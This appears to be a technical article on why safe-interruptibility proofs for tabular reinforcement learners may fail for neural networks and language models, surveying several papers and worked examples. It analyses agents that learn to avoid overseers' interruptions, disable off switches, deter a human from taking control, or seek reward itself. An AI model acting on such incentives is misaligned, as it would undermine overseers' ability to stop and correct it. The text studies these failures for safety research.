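# How generalization across states breaks safety arguments built on tabular learning

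## Tables, shared networks and state independence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more common. The theory was first developed for small problems, in which the agent can keep a table with a separate entry for every situation. Practitioners now use neural networks, which compute the agent's behavior in all situations from one set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Several arguments that a learning agent will remain safe, for instance that it will not learn to disable its own off switch, are proofs about agents that use tables. These proofs rely on state independence, which means that learning in one situation does not change what the agent has stored about the others. Neural networks do not in general have this property.

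### A robot with two jobs

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. A simplified version of this example is enough to define the basic terms.

A state is the situation the agent acts in. The robot has two states, "indoors" and "east yard". Each run begins indoors, where the robot can either sort a box or go out to the yard. It gets no reward for going out itself. Once outside, it carries boxes to the door one at a time and stays in the yard. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

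To compare policies, add up the rewards that follow from them, shrinking each one by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, carrying boxes forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and sorting forever is worth 6. The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated total of discounted reward from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. A tabular learner stores one such number for every pair of state and action:

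| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Correct Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Sort a box | 0.6 | Indoors | 8.7 |
| Indoors | Go to the east yard | 0 | East yard | 9 |
| East yard | Carry a box | 1 | East yard | 10 |

Going out is slightly better than sorting, 9 against 8.7. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Learners usually mix in some random actions to also find out about the alternatives.

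The robot starts without the numbers in the last column and has to estimate them. Q-learning, the best-known method, does this with one rule. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the change

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The first two terms in the bracket form the target: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The bracket as a whole is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of it the agent corrects at once.

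Suppose the robot has learned the correct values and then slips in the yard, receiving a reward of −5 instead of 1. The target is −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. With α = 0.5, the entry for carrying a box falls from 10 to 7. The two indoor entries stay at 9 and 8.7. Bista (2026) writes in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the rule "changes only one entry". If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the entries of a finite table converge to the correct values.

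Sarsa, a close relative, replaces the best next action with the one the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

If the robot sorts a box and then sorts another as an exploratory action, the Q-learning target for the first sort is 0.6 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.7, and the Sarsa target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 8.43. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the greedy policy even when another policy chooses the actions, while Sarsa learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its exploratory actions. This difference matters for safe interruptibility, which means that an overseer's repeated interruptions do not, in the limit, change the policy an agent learns for operating without interruptions.

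Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without needing a table of values to pick from. The agent completes a run, compares the reward with a baseline such as the average of similar runs, and makes the actions it took more likely if the reward was higher and less likely if it was lower. These methods can also use a table, with one list of action preferences per state, in which case a run changes the preferences only in the states it passed through. Whether a learner is state-independent therefore depends more on how it stores what it learns than on its learning rule.

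### Two states and one weight

Tables grow quickly with the number of state variables. Bista gives the example of a robot with five possible actions and a state made up of six variables, such as position, velocity and battery level, each divided into 20 steps. The table needs 320 million entries, even without camera images. A more serious limitation than memory is that a table contains no useful information about a state the agent has never visited, and in a large problem nearly every state is new.

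The remedy is function approximation, which computes the values or the policy for all states from one shared set of parameters. For example, suppose the warehouse also has a west yard, where the boxes weigh 0.8 times as much and earn 0.8 each, so the correct Q-value of carrying there is 8. A single parameter w can replace the two table entries for carrying boxes if the estimate is w times the weight of the box. With w = 10, the estimates are 10 and 8, which are both exactly right.

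Then the robot slips in the east yard, as before. Q-learning with shared parameters changes each parameter in proportion to the error and to how strongly the estimate at the visited state depends on that parameter. The error is 4 − 10 = −6, the box weight is 1 and α is 0.5, so w falls from 10 to 7. The east yard's estimate drops to 7, as it did in the table, but the west yard's estimate also drops, from 8 to 5.6, although the robot has not been there.

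Whether that is good depends on why the robot slipped. If ice covers both yards, the robot has learned about the west yard without having an accident there. If a broken step in the east yard caused the slip, the new estimate for the west yard is wrong. The update is the same in either case. Researchers call this effect interference, which *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as the degree to which an update at one state influences an agent's predictions at other states. Some authors use the word only for harmful effects, but the wider sense suits questions of safety better because the same mechanism produces both useful and mistaken generalizations.

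Bista notes that a table is a special case of function approximation, with one parameter for each entry. Every real network lies between that extreme and a single weight shared by all states, with some pairs of states sharing much and others little.

### What a penalty reaches in a table

Even with state independence, a penalty in one state of a table can affect earlier states, because their values are computed from those of later ones. After the slip, the east-yard entry is 7. The next time the robot steps out to that yard, the target for going out is 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the entry for going out falls from 9 to 7.65. Sorting, at 8.7, is now the better choice, so the slip in the yard has changed what the robot does indoors.

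In a longer problem, the penalty would travel further back, one step at a time. Some methods speed this up with eligibility traces, which keep a record of recently visited states so that one error can correct all of them at once. "One entry per update" therefore holds only for the one-step rules above. Even with traces, though, the correction only reaches states on the path the agent took.

In a table, the west yard's entry stays at 8 however many times the agent slips in the east yard, because no sequence of actions leads from the west yard to the east one. A penalty in a table spreads only to states from which the agent can reach the penalized one, so it makes no difference that the two yards look alike.

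In a network, a penalty affects the values of states that lead to the penalized one, as it would in a table, but it can also affect the values of other states through shared weights. If a trained agent begins to avoid the approach to a place where it met a penalty, that alone is not evidence of interference, because a tabular agent would learn to do the same. Better evidence would be a change in states from which the agent cannot reach the penalized one.

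The two routes can also reinforce each other. An update at one state may raise the estimate at the next state through shared weights, which raises the target for the first state and leads to another update. Bista describes the "deadly triad" of function approximation, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and off-policy learning. When all three are present, the values can grow without limit, even with a linear approximator. Q-learning with a network has all three, so the convergence proof for tables does not automatically apply to it.

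### Three meanings of state independence

State independence can mean any of three properties. A table has all three, which is probably why authors rarely specify which one their argument requires.

The plainest is local updating: an update changes only the visited entry. The single weight w already broke it.

Tables also allow free choice, meaning that the learner can pick its action in each state regardless of its choices in other states. Table entries can take any combination of values, so any combination of best actions is possible. Shared weights may rule some combinations out, but the Q-learning rule doesn't account for this. It takes the maximum over actions at the next state as if the best action were available whatever the agent does in other states. The 2018 paper *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, by Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, uses a chain of four states to show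 what can go wrong. Going forward moves the agent from each state to the next and gives a reward of 2 at the end. In the first state, the agent can instead take an immediate reward of 0.3, with a 10% chance of jumping to the fourth state. In the other states, it can either go forward or stop. The best plan is to go forward in every state, for a reward of 2.

The features in their example make that plan impossible. The estimated value of going forward is 0.8θ at the second state and −θ at the third, where θ is one shared weight. Stopping is worth 0 at both, so going forward requires a positive θ at the second state and a negative θ at the third. The best policy the weights can express takes the 0.3 and, if the jump to the fourth state happens, goes forward from there, for an expected 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Q-learning does worse, because the updates at the two middle states change θ in opposite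 directions. When exploration makes half the actions random, it converges to a policy worth 0.3. Lu and colleagues call this error delusional bias. They attribute it to the inconsistent choices rather than to imprecise estimates, because Q-learning reaches the best expressible policy when the conflicting updates are removed.

Any approximator of fixed capacity, even the largest network, cannot represent some combinations of choices across states. But a given task may not require any of those combinations. Large networks can express a great many policies, so this limit may seldom matter in practice.

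The remaining property is persistence, which means that what the agent learned about a state doesn't change while the agent is elsewhere. Just after the slip, the robot with the single weight has w at 7. If it then carries a hundred boxes in the west yard without incident, each one raises w slightly, and w ends at about 9.9. The estimate for the east yard rises with w, almost to 10, whereas a table would have kept it at 7. The robot has lost what it learned from the slip without returning to the east yard.

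Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) produced the same effect with a real network in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The agent moved on a 20 by 20 grid in one of two unconnected rooms. The goal was the bottom-right corner in the first room and the top-left in the second, and the agent's input included the room number, so it could always tell the rooms apart. A third of the way through training, the experimenters moved it permanently from the first room to the second. Its performance in the first room collapsed as it trained in the second, a loss of earlier learning called catastrophic forgetting. A linear Q-learner whose hand-built features kept the rooms entirely separate continued to perform well in the first.

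A learner can have some of these properties without the others. Lu and colleagues point out that their problem also arises when values are stored in an exact table but something else restricts the policies. In that case, updates are local but choice is not free. The two-room agent had all the information it needed to tell the rooms apart, and still forgot. A network that keeps training on old cases may retain what it learned about them even though none of its updates is local. A safety argument that fails because one property is missing might therefore be repaired without restoring the others.

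### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning in the later stages of its training. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, apply the terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The only reward is a score for the complete response, given at the end. The policy is the model itself, which gives a probability for every possible next token. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same scheme with a discount factor of 1, and includes the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message, in the state. One can also treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, whose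 probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

These states are too numerous to store in a table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of just ten tokens, so nearly every state the model encounters in use was absent from training, and its behavior there depends on generalization. The model is also usually trained with a policy gradient, which updates weights shared by all prompts. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* found that in networks trained this way, an update at one state strongly affected the policy at others, whereas networks trained on value estimates behaved more like lookup tables.

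The mapping also makes it unusually easy to tell the two routes of spread apart. Each action only adds to the text, so a state can be reached only through earlier portions of that same text. In a table, a penalty on one response could therefore spread back along that response toward its prompt, affecting other answers to the same prompt that branch off along the way. It could not reach a response to a different prompt, because no path connects them. When training on one set of prompts changes a model's answers to another set, the change has come through the shared weights.

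## Safety proofs for tabular learners and where they use independence

The best-known safety proofs for tabular learners concern interruptions. In the full version of Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, it rains half the time. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back indoors, so half of its trips outside earn nothing. If the robot learns from these shutdowns as part of the job, sorting boxes indoors looks better than it should. In other settings, an agent might learn to disable the button that stops it.

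One way to avoid this problem is to train the robot without interruptions until it has learned the best policy, and then add the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a guarantee for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them, which is harder to prove.

### Interruptions as part of the agent

Their approach was to treat an interruption as something that happens to the agent's policy and not to its environment. When an overseer interrupts, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, as if it had chosen to. An interruption scheme has three parts. A function I gives the probability that a situation calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a signal. An interruption policy π_INT supplies the actions that the agent then takes, such as stepping back. A number θ limits how reliably the agent complies. In state s,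 the agent takes action a with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s),

where π is the base policy, the one the agent would follow if left alone.

The limit θ is needed because an agent that always stops at the same place can never learn what lies beyond it. But θ must rise to 1 over time so that the agent eventually complies almost every time.

The definition of safe interruptibility then takes each moment in the interrupted agent's history and compares the reward that the best possible policy and the agent's base policy would each collect from that point on without further interruptions. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every function I and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which the gap between the two rewards shrinks to zero. In a weaker version, only the running average of the gap has to shrink to zero. The definition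 doesn't restrict how much reward the agent earns while people are interrupting it.

### Settling for 1.8 instead of 2

Orseau and Armstrong give an example of failure with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a earns 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps it in the first. In the second state, a again earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always taking b in the first state is worth 1.8.

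Suppose the overseer interrupts at least half the time in the second state. Taking a is then worth at most 1.75, because the agent gets 1 immediately, an expected 0.5 on the next step (0.25 after discounting), and at most 0.5 for everything afterwards. An agent that takes its interruptions into account will prefer b, stay in the first state and collect 1.8. The overseer never interrupts it again, so raising θ makes no difference and the gap of 0.2 remains.

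Q-learning avoids this mistake. The correct Q-values in the first state are 2 for a and 1.9 for b, and in the second state they are 2 for a and 1 for b. When the overseer forces b in the second state, the learner updates the entry for b toward its correct value of 1 and leaves the entry for a at 2. The next time the agent takes a in the first state, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the rule uses the value of the best action in the second state even if the agent then takes a different one. Interruptions affect how often the learner updates each entry, but not the value that entry converges toward. Theorem 14 of the paper extends this to all finite problems that meet its conditions.

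Sarsa makes the mistake because after an interruption the next action in its target is b. As θ rises, the first-state entry for a falls below 1.8 and the agent settles on b. Theorem 15 uses this example to show that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. The failure occurs even in a perfect table, so interference does not cause it. Orseau and Armstrong's repair, Safe Sarsa, changes only the next action used in the target, which the learner draws from its own base policy even if the overseer has forced a different one. Theorem 17 shows that this change makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

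### Where the proofs use the table

The proof of Theorem 14 is only a few lines long. If the interrupted agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, its Q-values converge to the correct ones. Its base policy becomes greedy over time, and a greedy policy with correct Q-values is optimal. Nearly all the work is in the convergence step, for which Orseau and Armstrong use an older lemma about random processes. Write x for a pair of state and action, and Δₜ(x) for the error in its entry at time t. The lemma covers processes of the form

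Δₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − αₜ(x)) Δₜ(x) + αₜ(x) Fₜ(x),

where Fₜ(x) is the error in the target for that pair. It has four conditions:

- There are finitely many pairs.
- For each pair, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The expected error in any target is at most γ times the largest error in the table, apart from a term that fades to zero.
- The variance of the targets stays within a bound that depends on the current errors.

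Suppose the largest error in the table is 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Every target is then, on average, within 9 of the correct value, because the next state's error is multiplied by γ. Enough updates bring every entry to within about 9, which brings the targets to within about 8.1 on average, and the errors continue to shrink toward zero in this way. The condition on learning rates ensures that the updates are large enough in total to correct an initial error of any size, but eventually small enough for the noise to average out.

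The equation keeps updates local because each state-action pair x has its own learning rate αₜ(x), which is zero whenever the agent visits a different pair. Once an entry's error has fallen from 10 to 9, updates to other entries can't raise it back to 10. With shared weights they can, so the largest error may not shrink at all.

The proof uses free choice at the end, when the greedy policy takes the best action in every state at once. The Q-learning target also uses it implicitly.

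Because each update to a table is local, earlier results persist, and the exploration schedule shows how much the proof depends on that persistence. Orseau and Armstrong let the agent explore with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and set θ to 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the overseer tries to interrupt on every visit. With m actions, the agent then takes an action favored by neither the overseer nor the greedy policy with probability cc′/(mn) on the nth visit. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent will try this action infinitely often. But with two actions and both constants equal to 1, it tries the action only about seven times on average in the first million visits. A table keeps the result of each try through hundreds of thousands of other updates, whereas a network that trains only on recent experience, like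 the two-room agent of Liu and colleagues, could lose it long before the next try.

### The equation and the process that solves it

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalizes the problem using a function that takes the agent's policy and the current state and returns the probabilities of the actions that the agent actually carries out. This covers interruptions, forbidden actions, worn-out motors and overseers who inspect the whole policy before letting the agent proceed. The paper analyzes a learning rule's target policy separately from whether the rule converges to it, while the 2016 proofs treat the two together.

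Q-learning aims at a solution of the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where R is the reward for carrying out a in s, and the average E is over the states s′ that may follow. The function that modifies actions does not appear in it. The solution is therefore the same whether or not anyone interferes with the agent, and a policy that is greedy with respect to it behaves as though all its chosen actions went through. This is Proposition 2, and its proof takes one sentence. It needs no table, no learning rates and no record of which states the agent visited.

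Theorem 5 concerns convergence. Langlois and Everitt write the update over the whole table, with a learning rate of zero for every state-action pair that the agent did not visit. Their proof uses essentially the same lemma as Orseau and Armstrong's, and Theorems 6 and 7 apply it to Q-learning and to a version of Sarsa that works like Safe Sarsa. A neural network's update does not fit this form because it generally also changes the values of pairs that the agent did not visit.

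The distinction saves part of the original argument, because a network that satisfied the Bellman equation exactly in every state would be unaffected by interruptions, just as a table is. The solution Q-learning aims for still contains no incentive to avoid the overseer, but shared weights remove the guarantee of reaching it. A real network satisfies the equation only approximately and tends to be most accurate in the states it trains on most. Interruptions change which states those are, so the overseer's influence, though absent from the equation, can return through the errors, which Proposition 2 does not cover. In some cases, such as the four-state chain of Lu and colleagues, no setting of the weights solves the equation.

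Even with a table, these theorems need the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. Adding random actions, the usual remedy, does not ensure this, because an action that an overseer always blocks is never carried out, however often the agent chooses it. Orseau and Armstrong dealt with this by keeping θ below 1. Langlois and Everitt have no such limit in their model and assume enough visits. Either way, the agent has to keep carrying out even the actions that an overseer most wants to block, which is a safety concern.

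The learner must also record the action it carried out rather than the one it chose. If it records the chosen action, it treats an interruption as the environment's response to that action, and Q-learning will learn to avoid being interrupted. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer might want this, for instance so that a robot learns to avoid damaging itself.

Their results also correct a common explanation of why Q-learning is safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, attributed its safety to off-policy learning. But the safe version of Sarsa is on-policy and converges to the same values as Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt conclude that safety depends on which equation a learner is solving.

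All of these proofs assume that the agent can see the complete state. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to simulated drones that see only part of the surrounding traffic. The drones use a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory of what has happened so far. During an override, this memory keeps updating on observations produced by maneuvers that the network did not choose. The altered memory made collisions more likely after the drone regained control, so an agent can pass every test of what it learns from interruptions and still behave worse after one. The best of three networks redesigned to account for interruptions reduced these collisions by 74%.

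### Policy search and a learner without a table

Orseau and Armstrong wrote at the end of their paper that they did not know whether all algorithms could easily be made safely interruptible. They gave policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, as an example.

Langlois and Everitt's Proposition 1 confirms this doubt for one family of such methods. Evolution strategies and other black-box searches try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so they look for the best policy given the interruptions. In the two-state example, such a search would select the policy that stays away from the overseer, because its total reward is 1.8 and the alternative's is at most 1.75. This would happen even if the policy were stored in a table, so state independence is not sufficient for safe interruptibility.

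Policy-gradient methods fit neither pattern. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, on a problem with one state and three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment favored whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Despite this, Q-learning always chose the first action, and it received −0.46 on average. An evolution strategy learned to choose the worst action most of the time and received 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and received −0.54, less than any of the others. Interference between states cannot explain this result, because there was only one state. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE to future work, so their theorems do not cover policy gradients even when the policy is a table.

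State independence is not necessary either. Orseau and Armstrong also consider a universal agent, an idealized learner that no computer could run. The agent has a list of all computable deterministic environments and follows the optimal policy for the first one that fits its experience. Occasionally it takes a run of random actions to test whether that hypothesis is right. A single surprising observation can make it abandon the hypothesis and change its behavior everywhere at once, so its updates are not local. They prove in Theorem 18 that this agent is still safely interruptible in the weaker sense if θ rises as 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

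The proof works without a table because the agent has other protections. Interruptions count as part of the agent, so no environment on the list includes them, and the optimal policy for each environment ignores them. Once experience rules out an environment, it stays ruled out. The true environment is on the list and experience never contradicts it, so the agent can switch from one environment to another only a finite number of times. A neural network lacks the last two protections, because it may be unable to express the right function, and later training can restore an error that earlier training removed.

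### Several learners at once

Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupts. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi et al., 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car gets a small penalty for driving too close, but it learns that doing so keeps both cars moving, because Adam is then afraid to take control even though he still can.

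When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so a definition based on optimal behavior is hard to apply. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires that the agents keep trying every action in every state, even as θ rises to 1. It also requires that, given the current tables, the state and the action, the probabilities of the possible next tables do not depend on θ.

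Their Theorem 2 shows that agents that see everyone's actions meet both conditions if they explore sufficiently and their update rule doesn't use θ. The reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the joint action, so θ doesn't affect the new value of the visited entry. The proof extends this to the whole table with the remark that "only one entry is updated per step".

This is the most explicit use of local updating in any of the papers, but the proof does not need it. In a network, too, the new weights depend only on the old weights, the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and θ has no further influence once the old weights, the state and the action are known. The condition on updates takes the visited state as given, so it does not account for how interruptions change which states the network trains on. A network can therefore satisfy the condition and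 still learn the wrong thing. The omission is harmless for a single tabular learner, because its entries converge to the same values whatever the proportions of visits, but in a network those proportions affect the result.

The problem is worse when each agent sees only its own actions. For Theorem 3, El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn a reward if they match. The overseer's interruptions push agent A toward 0 and agent B toward 1. If B already prefers 1, A's choice of 0 earns a reward only when B picks 0 while exploring and is not interrupted. This has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is B's exploration rate and θ is the probability of interruption. What A learns about its own action therefore depends on how often the overseer interrupts B. Keeping a separate table for each agent does not prevent this, because B's interruptions are part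 of A's environment.

Theorem 4 repairs this by giving every agent a signal when any of them has been interrupted, so that they can all discard those steps and learn from the rest. Discarding data is risky in general. For example, if all the interruptions happened on arrival at one particular state, deleting those steps would make that state appear unreachable. The repair works here because an interruption depends on the state and action, not on their outcome.

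El Mhamdi and colleagues recognized that their results might not carry over to neural networks. They note that even with tables, interruptions cause more updates for some state-action pairs than for others, which can steer the agents toward one equilibrium when several are possible. They add that a neural network "may overfit states where agents are pushed to by interruptions". They thought that training the network more often on stored experience from agents that had not been interrupted for a long time would probably solve this problem, but they did not test it. In the published NIPS reviews (2017), one reviewer had already raised the issue, noting that the analysis covered only tables and asking what the biggest obstacle to function approximation was. Another asked whether either definition of safe interruptibility implied the other.

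### What each result assumes

The table below uses the three meanings of state independence from the previous section: local updating, free choice and persistence.

| Result | Independence needed | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong: Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible | All three | Finitely many states, each reachable from every other; infinitely many visits to every pair; θ rises slowly |
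| Orseau and Armstrong: Sarsa is not safely interruptible | None for the failure itself, which occurs even in a table | An overseer who interrupts often in a state that the agent can avoid |
| Orseau and Armstrong: a universal agent is weakly safely interruptible | No local updating; evidence must persist, and the agent must be able to follow the best policy for any hypothesis | Deterministic, computable environment; endless exploration; unlimited computation |
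| Langlois and Everitt: the solution of the Bellman optimality equation ignores interruptions | Free choice | An exact solution |
| Langlois and Everitt: Q-learning and a safe version of Sarsa reach that solution | All three | Finitely many states; infinitely many visits to every pair; a record of the actions carried out |
| Langlois and Everitt: black-box search takes interruptions into account | None | The search finds the best policy |
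| El Mhamdi and colleagues: agents that see all actions are dynamically safely interruptible | None for the condition on single updates; all three for a guarantee about final behavior | Finitely many states; infinitely many visits to every pair; an update rule that does not use θ |
| El Mhamdi and colleagues: agents that see only their own actions are too, if they discard interrupted steps | As in the row above | As in the row above, plus a signal for every interruption |

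Every positive result about a learning process requires some form of endless exploration. Even a network with separate storage for every state would not meet the conditions of these theorems, because no agent visits everything infinitely often. Language models fall extremely far short of the conditions because they have so many states.

### Agents that cannot try everything

The AI researcher Alex Turner used this gap to argue against the common expectation that reinforcement learning will produce agents whose goal is reward itself. Convergence theorems seem to support that expectation. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner imagines a learner with a table of values for every situation in the world, including one on the other side of the planet where it could take an extremely rewarding drug. The high value spreads back through the table to the learner's present situation,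 so the learner goes to find the drug. Turner argues that real agents are not like this, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. He concludes that the theorems "don't apply even a little—even in spirit". His essay is about policy-gradient methods, which the tabular theorems were not designed for.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) supports the point about exploration by citing a proof that any agent guaranteed to become optimal in general environments must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. The paper's own agent gives up that guarantee. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a large loss is possible, so after a long period of good rewards it sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a trusted mentor when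 the value it expects falls below a threshold, and at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that, when it acts on its own, it never brings about an event of a sufficiently simple kind unless a mentor has already done so. The proof uses neither a table nor exhaustive exploration, although the agent is again an ideal that no computer could run exactly.

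Turner's argument counts against the safety theorems as much as against the theory he was criticizing. The same assumption that would make an agent a perfect reward maximizer also keeps interruptions from changing what Q-learning eventually learns. If real agents never come close to satisfying that assumption, the theorems give no reason to expect either outcome.

Several replies to Turner argued that something like the conclusion could still hold even without these assumptions. One commenter suggested that training produces agents that are "on-distribution optimal", meaning that they come close to maximizing reward in the states that training easily reaches and may do anything elsewhere. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that limited exploration could not explain why an agent would learn to pursue its task instead of its reward, unless the two matched perfectly in practice.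 Wherever they differ, a policy that aims at reward scores higher, and gradient descent will tend to select it.

Steve Byrnes gave more weight to exploration. He argued that an agent that already values its task could foresee that some experience would change its values and avoid it, as people avoid addictive drugs. He still preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that agents won't necessarily try to maximize reward. Richard Ngo agreed with Byrnes that an agent that has explored only part of its environment might learn other goals first. These arguments don't depend on convergence in the limit, because they are about what training favors along the way. Experiments can test that, but the theorems leave it open.

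Oliver Sourbut wrote that in simple policy-gradient training, an action the agent has never tried cannot be reinforced, "except as a side effect of generalisation by function approximation". Turner had advised that if an agent might press its own reward button early in training, the button should be kept away from it until it could foresee the effects. In a table, rewards earned in other states would not change the entry for pressing the button, but in a network, where states share weights, rewards for similar actions elsewhere could make the agent more likely to press the button the first time it gets the chance.

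## The mathematics of how one update reaches other states

When the warehouse robot slipped in the east yard, its estimate for the west yard fell from 8 to 5.6. A formula gives the size of such side effects for any learner that updates its parameters by gradient steps, whether it is a table or a language model.

### The kernel

Write x for the pair of state and action that the learner has just tried, x′ for any other pair, and w for the list of all its parameters. The gradient ∇Q(x) is a list of the same length, which gives the rate at which the estimate Q(x) changes as each parameter changes. If δ(x) is the error at x, meaning the target minus the old estimate, then Q-learning with shared parameters changes them by

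Δw = α δ(x) ∇Q(x).

A small change in the parameters moves the estimate at x′ by about ∇Q(x′) · Δw, where the dot is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

ΔQ(x′) ≈ α δ(x) k(x′, x), where k(x′, x) = ∇Q(x′) · ∇Q(x).

The change at x′ is the learning rate times the error at x times the inner product of the two gradients. This inner product, k, is called the kernel, or the neural tangent kernel when a network computes the estimates. The robot's estimate is w times the weight of the box, so its gradient is the box's weight, which is 1 in the east yard and 0.8 in the west. The kernel is therefore 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the change is 0.5 × (−6) × 0.8 = −2.4, as before.

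A kernel can also be negative. In the four-state chain of Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, the estimates at the two middle states are 0.8θ and −θ, so the kernel between them is −0.8. Any update that raises one estimate lowers the other.

In a table, each pair has its own parameter. The gradient for a pair is 1 at its own entry and 0 everywhere else, so the inner product is 1 if x and x′ are the same pair and 0 otherwise. The matrix of these inner products is the identity matrix. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) notes that an identity kernel turns deep Q-learning back into ordinary Q-learning.

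Most deep learners average their updates over a batch of stored experience. For this case Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, wrote the change in all the Q-values at once as

ΔQ ≈ α K D (TQ − Q).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values, D holds the share of the training data that comes from each pair, and TQ is the list of targets. In the deadly triad, K corresponds to function approximation, D to off-policy data, and TQ to targets built from the learner's own estimates. Interruptions change D, which affects only how fast each entry moves if K is the identity. But if K has nonzero entries off the diagonal, each estimate moves by a weighted sum of errors from many pairs, with weights that depend partly on D.

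With a linear approximator, the features fix the kernel and the formula is exact. In a network, the kernel changes as the parameters do. For example, the robot's single weight can be replaced by a product uv, the smallest possible two-layer network. Starting with u = 2 and v = 5 keeps the estimates at 10 and 8 and makes the kernel between the yards 0.8 × (u² + v²) = 23.2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the slip lowers u to 1.7 and v to 4.88. The formula gives an east-yard estimate of 8.26, but the true value is 8.30 because the changes in u and v also multiply each other. The update also lowers the kernel between the yards to 21.4, so the same error on a second slip would change the east-yard estimate slightly less.

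In this toy network, only the overall size of the kernel changes, but in a real one, which states resemble each other can also change. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) describes the kernel as changing with the network's measure of similarity, and as almost constant for very wide networks with very small learning rates. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) proved that the kernel stays constant during reinforcement learning in the limit of infinite width. But a constant kernel need not be the identity, and they point out that the choice and order of training batches still strongly affect the network's final output.

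### The same calculation for a language model

For each possible next token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked how one training step on a prompt x changes the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another prompt x′. For an answer of one token, the result is

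Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x),

where η is the learning rate and the neglected part is of order η². With a vocabulary of V tokens, G is a list of V numbers, and A and K are V-by-V matrices.

G is the gap between the model's prediction at x and the answer the developers want there. Suppose there are only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the training answer is "No", G is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). When the model is already nearly certain of the right answer, G is close to zero and the step has almost no effect on any state. In a policy-gradient step, an answer sampled from the model replaces the training answer, and G is multiplied by the reward minus the baseline, so a reward below the baseline reverses the direction of the step.

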